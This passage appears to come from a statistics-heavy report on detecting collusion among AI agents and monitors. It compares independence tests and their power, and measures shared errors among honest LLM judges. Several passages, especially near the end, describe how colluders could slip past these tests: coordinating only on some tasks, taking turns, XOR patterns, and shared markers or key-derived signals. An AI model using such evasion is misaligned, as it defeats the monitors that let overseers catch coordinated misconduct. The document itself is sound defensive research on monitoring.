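One of these measures is τ*, which Bergsma and Dassios introduced in 2014 and which also bears Yanagimoto's name. Choose four tasks at random and note the two on which agent A's outputs are lowest. The four tasks are concordant if agent B's outputs on those two are either both below or both above its outputs on the other two. Independent agents produce concordant sets of four a third of the time. On Drton and colleagues' scale,

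$$\tau^*=\frac{3}{2}\left(\text{share of concordant sets}-\frac{1}{3}\right),$$

which is 0 for independent agents and 1 when two agents rank all the tasks identically.

Suppose agent A's residuals are symmetric around zero and agent B's output is their absolute value. All three ordinary correlations are then zero. In any set of four tasks, the two where A's residuals are furthest from zero are also the two where B's outputs are highest. The set is concordant exactly when those two residuals have the same sign, because they are then A's two highest or two lowest. By symmetry, this holds for half of the sets, so τ* is 0.25.

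Hoeffding's D takes a different approach. It averages the squared gap between two agents' joint distribution and the product of their marginals. Under the null hypothesis, D and τ* behave like weighted sums of many squared normal variables instead of a single one. Drton and colleagues therefore had to derive a Gumbel limit with different constants. For τ*, the alarm condition is

$$\frac{\pi^4(n-1)}{54}\max_{i<j}\tau^*_{ij}-4\log p+\log\log p+\frac{\pi^4}{36}>Q_\alpha,$$

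where $Q_\alpha$ is 4.52 for a 5 percent test. In the example, the threshold is 0.12, well below the 0.25 from the absolute-value pattern. The proof also needs more tasks relative to agents, because log p must be small compared with roughly $n^{1/8}$.

The next table compares the measures for 200 agents and 100 tasks. The computing times are Drton and colleagues' measurements for a single pair multiplied by 19,900, the number of pairs among 200 agents.

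| Measure | When a long-run value of zero guarantees that two agents are independent | Maximum test threshold | Time for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Jointly normal outputs | 0.47 | 1.2 seconds |
| Spearman | Jointly normal outputs | 0.47 | 2.4 seconds |
| Kendall | Jointly normal outputs | 0.32 | 1.3 seconds |
| Hoeffding's D | Outputs with a joint density | 0.066 | 5.4 seconds |
| τ* | Discrete outputs, outputs with a joint density, or mixtures | 0.12 | 3.3 seconds |

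Computing time rarely matters when choosing a measure, although with 800 tasks τ* would take about seven minutes and Spearman's rho less than seven seconds. All five measures compare only two agents at a time, so none can detect the XOR triple.

### Ties in votes and ratings

The theory assumes continuous marginal distributions, which rule out ties. Votes and ratings produce ties, so they violate this assumption, and how badly this affects the tests depends on how uneven the votes are.

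Suppose all 200 agents are independent monitors and each rejects exactly k of the 100 submissions. The auditor gives tied votes their average rank, which makes Spearman's rho equal to Pearson's coefficient, and uses the threshold of 0.474. If k = 50, counting the possible overlaps between two monitors gives a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. If k = 10, two monitors cross the threshold when they share at least six rejections. This is unlikely for any one pair, but the probability that at least one of the 19,900 pairs does so is about 47 percent. If k = 2, a single shared rejection gives a correlation of 0.49. Some monitors must share one because there are 400 rejections and only 100 submissions, so a false alarm is certain.

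The sum test is less fragile. With k = 10, its null mean is still 201.01, its standard deviation rises by about 7 percent, and its false alarm rate is about 6 percent.

Drton and colleagues suggest breaking ties at random. This restores the correct null distribution but adds noise that makes collusion harder to detect. If two monitors each reject half the submissions and always agree, random tie-breaking lowers their expected Spearman correlation from 1 to about 0.75. If they reject 10 percent, it falls to about 0.27, and the maximum test would usually miss their agreement.

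It is better to keep the ties and shuffle each agent's column separately, as in the dHSIC test. Every shuffled table has the same number of rejections per monitor as the real one, so the threshold reflects how uneven the votes are. Zhao and Ma use this method for their own tests and prove that it controls the false alarm rate. Like the formulas, shuffling requires i.i.d. rounds.

Two columns of zero-one votes are independent whenever their long-run correlation is zero, so the auditor gains nothing from using τ* on them. With five-point ratings, one agent's ratings can rise and then fall as another's increase, and correlation can miss this. τ* with a threshold set by shuffling is a reasonable choice for such ratings.

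### False alarms with skewed or heavy-tailed outputs

Continuous outputs can cause the same problem as rare rejections. If two agents each produce one enormous value, and happen to do so on the same task, that task dominates their Pearson correlation. With thousands of pairs, such coincidences are common. Jiang's original proof excluded very heavy tails by assuming that moments of order above 30 are finite. According to Han and colleagues, later work lowered the required order to 6.

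In May 2026, Zhao, Wang and Feng measured how often the tests raise false alarms. They simulated between 100 and 400 independent variables with 100 or 200 samples, with all variables following a normal distribution, a heavy-tailed t distribution with three degrees of freedom, or a skewed chi-square distribution. They ran each of the twelve settings 1,000 times at a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent. The table gives the range of false alarm rates across settings, in percent.

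| Test | Normal data | Heavy-tailed or skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, sum | 3.3–5.5 | 5.9–9.4 |
| Pearson, maximum | 1.1–2.2 | 76.2–100 |
| Spearman, sum | 4.3–5.2 | 4.3–6.0 |
| Spearman, maximum | 1.2–2.8 | 1.1–3.8 |
| τ*, maximum | 3.0–5.3 | 3.6–5.6 |
| Hoeffding's D, maximum | 6.1–8.8 | 5.6–8.8 |

The Pearson maximum test is useless on the heavy-tailed and skewed data, and more data did not help. With 400 variables and 200 samples, it raised false alarms in 100 percent of runs on heavy-tailed data and 99.4 percent on skewed data. The Spearman version's false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent in every setting.

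In theory, the Spearman test's false alarm rate depends only on the numbers of variables and samples. But with 100 of each, the simulated rates were 1.2 percent for normal data and 3.8 percent for skewed data, a wider gap than 1,000 runs would normally produce by chance. This is a reason for some caution about individual entries, but the discrepancy is tiny compared with the Pearson test's failure.

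Agents' bids, costs and answer lengths can easily be skewed, so an auditor should use ranks by default for the maximum test. For residuals, this means subtracting the predictions and then ranking what remains.

### Combining the tests

The sum test works better when many pairs are weakly dependent, and the maximum test works better when a few pairs are strongly dependent. An auditor seldom knows which case to expect, and running both tests at the 5 percent level would raise the overall false alarm rate to almost 10 percent.

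Li and Xue proved that the two statistics are asymptotically independent under the null hypothesis, both for covariances and for Spearman correlations. The largest correlation is one of the terms in the sum, but its contribution is small. In the example, a correlation right at the maximum test's threshold adds only 0.22 to a sum whose standard deviation is 1.99, so knowing the maximum barely helps predict the sum. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for a broad class of dependent normal variables in *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*. They also cite earlier work showing that asymptotic independence fails for variables with infinite variance, where the largest term dominates the sum.

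Because the two tests are independent, their p-values are easy to combine. An auditor can raise an alarm when the smaller p-value is below 2.53 percent, which gives a combined false alarm rate of 5 percent. Another option is Fisher's rule, which adds up −2 log of each p-value and compares the total with a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom. *Testing Independence Between High-Dimensional Random Vectors Using Rank-Based Max-Sum Tests* (Wang, Liu and Feng, 2024) uses Fisher's rule to test whether two groups of variables are independent of each other. An auditor could use such a test to check whether a team of monitors is independent of the agents it monitors, while allowing dependence within each group.

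Between the sum and the maximum lie statistics that add up higher powers of the correlations. In a sum of squares, a correlation of 0.4 counts 16 times as much as one of 0.1. In a sum of fourth powers it counts 256 times as much, and in a sum of sixth powers 4,096 times. Zhao, Wang and Feng call the sums of second, fourth and sixth powers L2, L4 and L6. Their formulas for Spearman's rho give these thresholds for 200 agents and 100 tasks:

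| Statistic | Null mean | Alarm above | Correlation at which one pair alone would raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (sum of squares) | 201.01 | 204.29 | None |
| L4 (sum of fourth powers) | 6.00 | 6.22 | 0.69 |
| L6 (sum of sixth powers) | 0.294 | 0.315 | 0.53 |
| Maximum | – | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The last column assumes that all other pairs contribute their expected amounts.

Zhao and Ma's test, which also lies between the maximum and sum tests, adds up only the k largest squared correlations. Setting k = 1 gives the maximum test, and setting k = N, the number of pairs, gives the sum test.

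The three power sums are asymptotically independent of the maximum but not of one another. As the number of tasks grows, the correlation between L2 and L4 approaches 0.87, and that between L4 and L6 approaches 0.91. Fisher's rule would count this overlapping evidence more than once. Zhao, Wang and Feng instead use the Cauchy rule, which tolerates dependence. It converts each p-value $P_a$ into a tangent, averages the four tangents and converts the average back:

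$$C=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{a}\tan\left\{\pi\left(\tfrac12-P_a\right)\right\},\qquad P=\frac12-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan C.$$

Under the null hypothesis, each tangent has a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that a single very small p-value dominates the average, so dependence among the p-values has little effect on the probability of an extreme average.

Suppose the p-values for L2, L4, L6 and the maximum are 0.30, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. The tangents are 0.73, 3.08, 7.92 and 31.82. Their average is 10.89, which gives a combined p-value of 0.029, so the auditor raises an alarm. Multiplying the smallest p-value by four, the simplest correction for running four tests, would give 0.04.

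The rule has a weakness when a p-value is close to 1. If the p-value for L2 were 0.99 instead of 0.30, its tangent would be −31.82 and would cancel the evidence from the maximum. The combined p-value would rise to 0.11, and the test would not raise an alarm. Taking the smallest p-value avoids this problem.

Zhao, Wang and Feng prove that the Cauchy rule's false alarm rate is accurate as the test size approaches zero, so it is approximate at 5 percent. In their simulations, the combined Spearman test raised false alarms in 4.2 to 7.0 percent of runs. But combining tests does not correct an unreliable component test, and the combined Pearson test raised false alarms in at least 95.7 percent of runs on heavy-tailed or skewed data.

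### What an alarm identifies

An alarm from the maximum test identifies a specific pair of agents. The auditor can list every pair above the threshold, and the probability that the list includes any independent pair is at most about 5 percent, because the threshold accounts for all 19,900 comparisons. The agents in a listed pair may both be following a third agent or share a base model, rather than coordinating directly with each other.

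An alarm from the sum test does not identify which agents are coordinating. Even a pair with a correlation of 1 raises the expected total by only 0.99, and an alarm requires an excess of 3.28, so the evidence normally comes from many pairs that would each look unremarkable. To narrow the search, the auditor can add up each agent's 199 squared correlations with the other agents. An independent agent has an expected total of 199/99 = 2.01, and an agent well above that deserves a closer look, with the threshold adjusted for checking 200 agents.

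When a combined test raises an alarm, the auditor should look at the separate p-values. If the maximum test's p-value is small, there is a specific pair of agents to investigate. If only the L2 p-value is small, the auditor has evidence that the group is not independent, but no particular pair to investigate.

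## Power against small and large colluding groups, proved and simulated

No single test of independence is best against every colluding group. The maximum test makes little use of many weak correlations, while in the sum test, random variation among thousands of honest pairs can hide a small group. The strength of correlation needed to detect colluders therefore depends on how many of them there are.

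### How strong the correlation must be

Suppose only one pair of agents colludes. The estimated correlation between two independent agents has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the largest of N such estimates typically lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations from zero. Since N is about p²/2, the largest chance correlation is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{n}}\approx 2\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}.$$

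For 200 agents and 100 tasks, this is 0.46, close to the maximum test's alarm threshold of 0.474. If a colluding pair has a true correlation of about 0.47, its sample correlation exceeds the threshold roughly half the time.

Han and colleagues prove that the power of rank-based maximum tests approaches 1 when at least one correlation exceeds a large enough multiple of √(log p / n). They also prove that no test can improve on this rate against sparse dependence. If the auditor knows only that the largest correlation is some fixed fraction of √(log p / n), every test of size 5 percent has barely more than 5 percent power in the worst case.

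A calculation for normally distributed outputs shows where this limit comes from. Suppose one pair, picked at random from the N pairs, has correlation ρ. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are with such a pair and without one. When all agents are independent, this ratio has mean 1 and variance

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)^{-n}-1}{N}.$$

If the variance is tiny, the ratio is nearly always close to 1, and the data provide almost no evidence about whether a pair is colluding. The power of any test can exceed its size by at most half the square root of this variance. In the example, √(log p / n) is 0.23, and at that correlation no test of size 5 percent can have power above 10.4 percent. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 45 percent. An auditor with 100 tasks therefore cannot reliably find a lone pair this weakly correlated with any test.

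The sum test depends on the total squared correlation instead. If k agents all have correlation ρ with one another, they add about k(k−1)ρ²/2 to a sum whose standard deviation is p/n. A test of size 5 percent has about even odds of detecting them when

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\rho^2\approx 1.645\,\frac{p}{n},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho\approx\frac{1.8}{k}\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}.$$

In the example, the colluders must add about 3.3 to the sum for the sum test to have a 50 percent chance of raising an alarm. A pair with identical outputs adds far less and raises that chance only from 5 percent to about 13 percent. Even with three agents whose outputs are identical, the chance is slightly below 50 percent.

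The next table shows the rank correlation within the group at which each test has about even odds of raising an alarm, for 200 agents and 100 tasks. The last column is for a test that adds up the correlations without squaring them.

| Colluders | Maximum test | Sum test | Sum without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | None | None |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.58 | None |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.47 | None |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
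| 16 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

These approximate figures assume normally distributed outputs, the same positive correlation between every pair of colluders, and independence among all other agents. "None" means that the test would have less than a 50% chance of detecting the colluders even if their outputs were identical.

The maximum test also benefits from larger groups, because each extra pair of colluders adds an estimate that could cross the threshold. But the sum test improves faster and overtakes it at about nine colluders. Four times as many tasks would roughly halve the correlation that either test can detect, so collecting more tasks barely changes the group size at which the sum test overtakes. Adding agents increases that group size roughly in proportion to √(p/log p), where p is the number of agents.

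Adding up the correlations without squaring them makes the test far more sensitive to very large groups, because the positive and negative correlations of honest pairs mostly cancel. This version becomes more sensitive than the ordinary sum test at about 20 colluders. It is nearly useless against small groups, but an auditor who expects most of the agents to move together should include it.

Running the sum and maximum tests together reduces power only slightly. With the stricter cutoff of 2.53 percent for each p-value, the maximum test's threshold rises from 0.474 to 0.489, and the sum test requires a correlation about 9 percent higher.

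### Agents that act only once

All these calculations use many tasks. An auditor may have only one, for example if hundreds of agents vote once on whether to release a product. The auditor cannot estimate any correlation from a single row of data, but the outputs may still be suspiciously far from their expected average or close together.

Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012), in *Detection of Correlations*, work out when this is enough. In their model, each of p variables is standard normal, and either all are independent or an unknown group of k have pairwise correlation ρ. In the second case, the colluders follow the same one-factor model as Xu and colleagues' bidders, in which a shared draw U has weight √ρ in each colluder's output.

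This draw shifts all the colluders in the same direction. It moves the total of all p outputs by k√ρ U, while the total's standard deviation under independence is √p. The squared ratio of the shift to the standard deviation is therefore about ρk²/p.

The squared-sum test adds up all the outputs and raises an alarm if the total is too far from zero. If the outputs are independent, the squared total behaves like p times a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. With colluders, the multiplier rises to p + ρk(k−1). Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that the test becomes reliable as ρk²/p grows without limit and has no power as ρk²/p approaches zero. When k²/p is large, no other test works under substantially weaker conditions.

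When 100 of 200 agents collude with a correlation of 0.5, a squared-sum test at the 5 percent level has a power of 70 percent. When 16 agents collude, its power is only 19 percent, even if their outputs are identical.

When k²/p is small, detection is possible only if the colluders' outputs are almost identical. For this case, Arias-Castro and colleagues use a goodness-of-fit test. The auditor converts each output to its percentile under the normal distribution, divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, and raises an alarm if any bin contains too many agents. Honest agents spread evenly across the bins, while near-identical colluders fall into a few of them. Apart from logarithmic factors, the test works when 1 − ρ is much smaller than (k²/p)² and k is much larger than log p. With 30 colluders among 10,000 agents, (k²/p)² is 0.0081, so the correlation must be at least about 0.99.

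The ratio k²/p also appears in the proof that no test can do much better. It is the average number of agents that two random groups of size k share. If groups rarely overlap, each possible group produces a different weak signal, and averaging over all possible groups dilutes the evidence. The usual proof bounds the variance of the likelihood ratio, but it fails here because that variance is infinite once ρ(k−1) reaches 1. Arias-Castro and colleagues instead assume that the auditor knows the value of U. This can only help the auditor, and it leaves a simpler problem in which the variance is finite for moderate values of U.

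For 200 agents, 5 of them colluding, their bound implies that the false alarm rate and the probability of missing the group add up to at least 30 percent unless the correlation exceeds about 0.97. With 16 colluders, that threshold falls to about 0.46. The maximum test on 100 tasks has a 50 percent chance of detecting those groups at correlations of 0.36 and 0.27, respectively.

Extra information about who might be colluding lets the auditor detect much weaker correlation. If the agents have a natural order, such as the order in which an operator launched them, the auditor might suspect only blocks of k neighbours. There are then p possible groups, and the required correlation falls to roughly log(p/k)/k, ignoring constants. For 16 colluders among 200 agents, that is about 0.16. The auditor can compute the squared total for each block and take the largest. *Detecting a Path of Correlations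 in a Network* considers groups that form a path, which could describe agents that pass information along a chain.

One-shot tests need strong assumptions about honest behaviour. The auditor must know each agent's normal mean and variance in advance, perhaps from earlier tasks, because shuffling a column with one entry changes nothing. If the auditor's prediction is too low for this task, every honest agent's residual is too high, and the squared-sum test will raise an alarm. With only one row, the auditor cannot distinguish this prediction error from a shared draw among colluders.

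### Searching every possible group

If the auditor does not know which agents are colluding, an obvious approach is to examine every possible group and keep the most suspicious one. The generalised likelihood ratio test scores each group of k agents by how much better a correlation of ρ within the group explains the data than independence does. It raises an alarm if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

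Arias-Castro and colleagues show that this test is nearly optimal for blocks of neighbours but can fail badly when any k agents may be colluding. With one observation, its total error does not approach zero if ρ is below 0.6 and k grows more slowly than $p^{0.7}$. For 10,000 agents, $p^{0.7}$ is about 630, while the squared-sum test begins to be useful at around √p, or 100 colluders. In a range between those sizes, adding up all the outputs works better than examining every group.

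The test fails because some groups of honest agents look more like colluders than the real colluders do. When the correlation is moderate, the colluders' outputs lie within a limited distance of zero. Among thousands of honest agents, at least k will have outputs beyond that distance on the same side of zero, so the highest score comes from honest agents whether or not anyone is colluding. The squared-sum test avoids this problem because it makes only one comparison.

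A search is more useful when the auditor has many tasks. The auditor can add up the correlations within each possible group of nine among 200 agents and take the largest total. With 100 tasks and a threshold that accounts for the number of groups searched, this search has a 50% chance of detecting a colluding group when the correlation within it is about 0.22. For the sum and maximum tests, the correlation must be 0.31 to give the same chance. The estimate for the search is conservative because the threshold ignores the overlap between groups.

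But there are 1.2 × 10¹⁵ groups of nine, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about two weeks. Checking every group of 16 would take it more than five million years and, with 100 tasks, would lower the required correlation only from the sum test's 0.17 to 0.16. The search's advantage grows with more data. With 10,000 tasks, it would need a correlation of about 0.010, compared with 0.017 for the sum test.

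Arias-Castro and colleagues do not know whether a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the generalised likelihood ratio test for arbitrary groups. Their follow-up on repeated observations, *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample* (2012), cites work on the closely related hidden clique problem. The task in that problem is to find a secret group whose members are all connected to one another in an otherwise random network. An exhaustive search can find much smaller groups than the standard fast methods, which need on the order of √p members. Colluding agents form a similar pattern if the auditor connects every two agents whose outputs are positively correlated.

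Small groups of colluders can still be detected in practice, because the maximum test is fast and finds them when at least one pair is strongly correlated. The difficult cases are medium-sized groups whose correlations are too weak for the maximum test and too few for the sum test. An auditor who can narrow the list of suspects, for example to agents with the same owner, avoids both the computation and much of the correction for multiple comparisons.

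### Simulated power

Simulations show the same contrast between sparse and dense dependence. Li and Xue simulated 200 normal variables with 200 samples, using tests based on Spearman's rho with a nominal size of 5 percent. When only one pair was correlated, at 0.41, the sum test had a power of 7 percent and the maximum test 92 percent. When every pair had a correlation of about 0.05, the sum test detected the dependence every time and the maximum test 22 percent of the time. A combined test, which adds the two statistics after standardising them, had a power of 91 percent in the first setting and 99.9 percent in the second.

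Li and Xue also prove that a covariance-based version of their combined test has power approaching 1 against both kinds of dependence, but the theorem covers dense dependence only when the total squared covariance is much larger than p log² p. For 200 variables, p log² p is about 5,600, while the total in their simulation was about 50. Another condition limits how much of the dependence can come from a single shared factor. One large group that follows the one-factor model cannot meet both conditions, so the guarantee does not cover this simple form of collusion, although the simulation suggests that the test still works there.

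Zhao, Wang and Feng varied the size of the group. They simulated 200 variables and 100 samples, the same dimensions as the running example, and picked between 2 and 16 variables at random to be correlated. They ran each setting 1,000 times. For normal data, the power at the two extremes was:

| Test | 2 correlated variables | 16 correlated variables |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's D, maximum | 0.895 | 0.287 |
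| Hoeffding's D, sum of sixth powers | 0.844 | 0.324 |
| Hoeffding's D, sum of squares | 0.339 | 0.794 |
| Pearson, sum of squares | 0.075 | 0.727 |

The maximum test lost power with larger groups because Zhao, Wang and Feng made the correlations weaker as the group grew, from 0.56–0.61 for two variables to 0.20–0.22 for sixteen. The sum test gained power because the total squared correlation still rose, from about 0.3 to about 5. If the correlations had stayed the same, both tests would have gained power as the group grew.

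We can check the approximations for the running example against the Pearson results. The same method predicts a power of about 7 percent for the sum test with two variables and 76 percent with sixteen, close to the simulated 7.5 and 72.7 percent.

The sum test based on Hoeffding's D detects a lone pair much better than the one based on Pearson's coefficient. For weakly correlated normal variables, D is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so squaring D is like raising the correlation to the fourth power, which gives strong pairs more weight. Part of the difference also comes from false alarms. With 100 samples and 200 independent normal variables, the sum test based on D raised false alarms 7.6 percent of the time and the maximum test 8.8 percent, so the reported figures slightly overstate their power.

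Zhao, Wang and Feng's combined test was rarely as powerful as the best test for a particular group size, but an auditor could lose much more power by picking the wrong single test.

### Non-linear groups and chains

Zhao, Wang and Feng also passed the correlated normal values through two wave-shaped functions, so the outputs no longer rose steadily with the inputs. With 16 correlated variables, the tests had the following power. All except the Pearson test are combined tests.

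| Measure | Sine of the cube root | Sine of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, sum of squares only | 0.960 | 0.330 |
| Hoeffding's D | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| τ* | 0.789 | 0.764 |
| Kendall | Lower than D and τ* | 0.751 |
| Spearman | Lower than D and τ* | 0.707 |

The cube-root function keeps the sign of nearly every underlying value, so two outputs still tend to share a sign, which Pearson's coefficient detects. The function based on the cube rises steadily only while the underlying value is between about −1.26 and 1.26. Beyond that range it oscillates, so extreme values produce large outputs with almost random signs. These outputs dominate Pearson's coefficient, while ranks give more weight to the 79 percent of values in the range where the function rises steadily.

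An auditor who does not know the form of the dependence has good reason to use Hoeffding's D or τ*, which did well in both cases. But these groups were also more strongly correlated before the transformation: with 16 variables, the correlations were 0.47–0.49 for the cube root and 0.50–0.51 for the cube, more than twice those in the normal simulation. The power figures therefore do not show that non-linear dependence is as easy to detect as linear dependence.

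Zhao and Ma looked more closely at groups between the sparse and dense extremes. Their adaptive test combines the sum of the five largest squared correlations with sums over larger shares of the pairs. In January 2026 they compared its power with that of four other tests on 100 variables, with 100 or 200 samples, after adjusting the thresholds so that all five tests had the same false alarm rate. The adaptive test was best or nearly best in most settings and had its clearest advantage at moderate sparsity. The ordinary sum test was slightly better when the dependence was very dense. The maximum test worked well only when very few pairs were correlated. A test that uses the smaller of the p-values from the sum and maximum tests had less power than the adaptive test in every setting.

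Zhao and Ma's simulated groups are closer to chains than to groups with one shared signal, because the correlation between two members falls rapidly with the distance between them. In a group of ten, the nine neighbouring pairs have correlations of about 0.36, and pairs two steps apart have about 0.13. Zhao and Ma count all 45 pairs as correlated, but the nine neighbouring pairs account for almost 90 percent of the total squared correlation. This pattern suits a test that adds up the few largest values. Agents that each copy the previous one might produce it, but the adaptive test's advantage could be smaller for colluders who all follow the same signal.

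Kernel tests of joint dependence did poorly in Han and colleagues' simulations, where only eight off-diagonal entries of the correlation matrix were nonzero. Han and colleagues compared two of these tests with their own rank-based maximum tests on 50, 200 and 800 variables. On normal data, one kernel test had low power, and the other lost power as the number of variables grew. The maximum tests controlled false alarms and had high power for every distribution tried, and the test based on Kendall's tau did slightly better than the one based on Spearman's rho.

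### What simulated groups leave out

The simulated colluders are correlated in the same way in every sample, but real agents might coordinate only on tasks where it benefits them. Suppose two agents give identical outputs on 40 percent of tasks and act independently on the rest. Their overall rank correlation is 0.4, and with 100 tasks the maximum test would usually fail to detect them. If the auditor could guess which 40 tasks they coordinated on, for example because those tasks involved the most money, and tested only those, the correlation would be 1 and the test would detect the collusion.

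Many of the simulations also use only positive correlations, but agents that take turns have negative ones. If k agents all have the same correlation with one another, it cannot be lower than −1/(k−1). Sixteen agents could therefore coordinate perfectly, with exactly one bidding high in every round, and have pairwise correlations of only −0.067. This would add only about 0.5 to the sum test's total. With 200 agents and 100 tasks, the test would detect such a group about 8 percent of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm. The maximum test would do no better.

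Jointly normal groups cannot contain an XOR pattern, and Zhao, Wang and Feng's wave-shaped functions cannot create one because they transform each variable separately. High power in these simulations is therefore not evidence that a test would detect an XOR triple.

Power also depends on whether the auditor sees the monitors' scores or only their votes. Suppose two monitors assign normally distributed risk scores and reject a submission when its score is above average. If the auditor sees the scores, the maximum test has a 50% chance of detecting this pair when their Pearson correlation is about 0.49. If the auditor sees only the votes, the scores must have a correlation of about 0.68 for the same chance of detection, because a vote does not show how far the score was from the average.

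All these power calculations also assume that the agents outside the group are independent. This matters most for the sum test, which can detect very weak dependence when many agents share it. Xu and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.05 between agents on the same base model. If every pair among 200 honest agents had that correlation, the sum test would have a 50% chance of raising an alarm after about ten tasks. The maximum test would need almost 9,000 tasks for the same chance of detecting a single pair with that correlation. The sum test could therefore flag a large group of honest agents long before either test detected two weakly coordinated colluders.

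## Experiments on dependence among models that are not colluding

Honest language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. Given enough tasks, a test of exact independence would flag most groups of honest models. An auditor therefore needs to know how much of the dependence comes from the tasks and how much remains after accounting for them.

### Shared mistakes across companies

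*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent.

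They then used a regression to estimate which shared features go with higher agreement. The table gives the rise in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | Not measured |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On Helm, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared developer for how correlated two models' errors are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same pattern. An auditor therefore cannot assume that strong models from different companies err independently.

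But random picking is a low benchmark, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70 percent of mistaken models choose one wrong option, 20 percent another and 10 percent the third, two mistaken models that choose independently will agree 54 percent of the time. Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured must therefore come from how tempting each question's wrong options are.

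Models with different designs can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, with three language models that reason before they answer. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts matched its answer. If their errors were independent, 50.3 percent would be expected to match. The human labels may be wrong in some of these cases, which would make all the judges appear wrong together.

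### How many independent votes a panel is worth

The nine judges that Kohli studied had errors with an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts this into a number of independent votes. Suppose p judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation $\bar r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{1}{p^2}\left[p\sigma^2+p(p-1)\bar r\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{p}\left[1+(p-1)\bar r\right].$$

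The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{p}{1+(p-1)\bar r}.$$

For Kohli's panel this is 9/4.13, or 2.18. As p grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar r$, about 2.6, so adding judges with the same average correlation could not take the panel beyond that. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on three tasks from the same collection and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

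The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how often every judge on a panel is wrong. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Multiplying their error rates, which assumes independence, predicts 0.04 such items, while treating the panel as 2.18 independent judges predicts about 86. The number of independent judges a panel is worth also depends on what the panel is for. When Li and colleagues measured how well the same 32 judges reproduced the spread of human opinion, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 independent human labels.

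For monitors, the most important quantity is often the probability that all of them miss a flaw. If two monitors miss flaws with probabilities $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their misses have correlation r, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to ask whether monitors from different model families make a safer pair. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true and used probes to read the verdicts from the models' activations. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. For two monitors that each miss 10 percent of flaws, choosing them from different families would lower the joint miss rate from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. But if the monitor from the other family misses 15 percent, the joint rate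 is 4.3 percent, no better than that of the same-family pair.

In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairing models from different families had a small and inconsistent benefit. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for two models from different families. With a second type of probe, the figures were 8.4 percent for the same family and 8.9 percent for different families. In Kohli's data, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

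The sum test would flag Kohli's honest panel after a few dozen items.

### Separating the task from the agents

Judges can have a low number of effective votes without being linked to one another. Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled human answers, so the labels were independent given the item. Each simulated panel was still worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, because every panel does worse on confusing items.

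Repeated sampling provides the clearest evidence on the dependence that remains after accounting for the task. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate 529 quantities and collected about 350 answers per model to each question. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's overall bias, its average additional error on that question, and a residual.

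Fortuna and Bertalanič found that, across questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906 if the answers came from the same model and 0.591 if they came from different models. They then looked at teams of copies of one model before the copies had communicated. After they subtracted the average error for the question and the run, teammates' residuals were almost independent, with correlations of −0.010 to 0.032, depending on the model.

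Subtracting only the question's average still left a correlation of up to 0.65, because some runs used a different version of the prompt and all members of a team received the same version. An auditor who did not know about the prompt change could easily mistake its effect for coordination.

Subtracting each agent's own average on a task can hide collusion. If two colluding monitors always approve submissions that contain a certain marker, the subtraction removes this behaviour and their residuals look independent. The same would happen if colluders derived a shared signal from a secret key and the task's public identifier, a scheme that Xu and colleagues describe, because they would repeat the signal every time the task was rerun.

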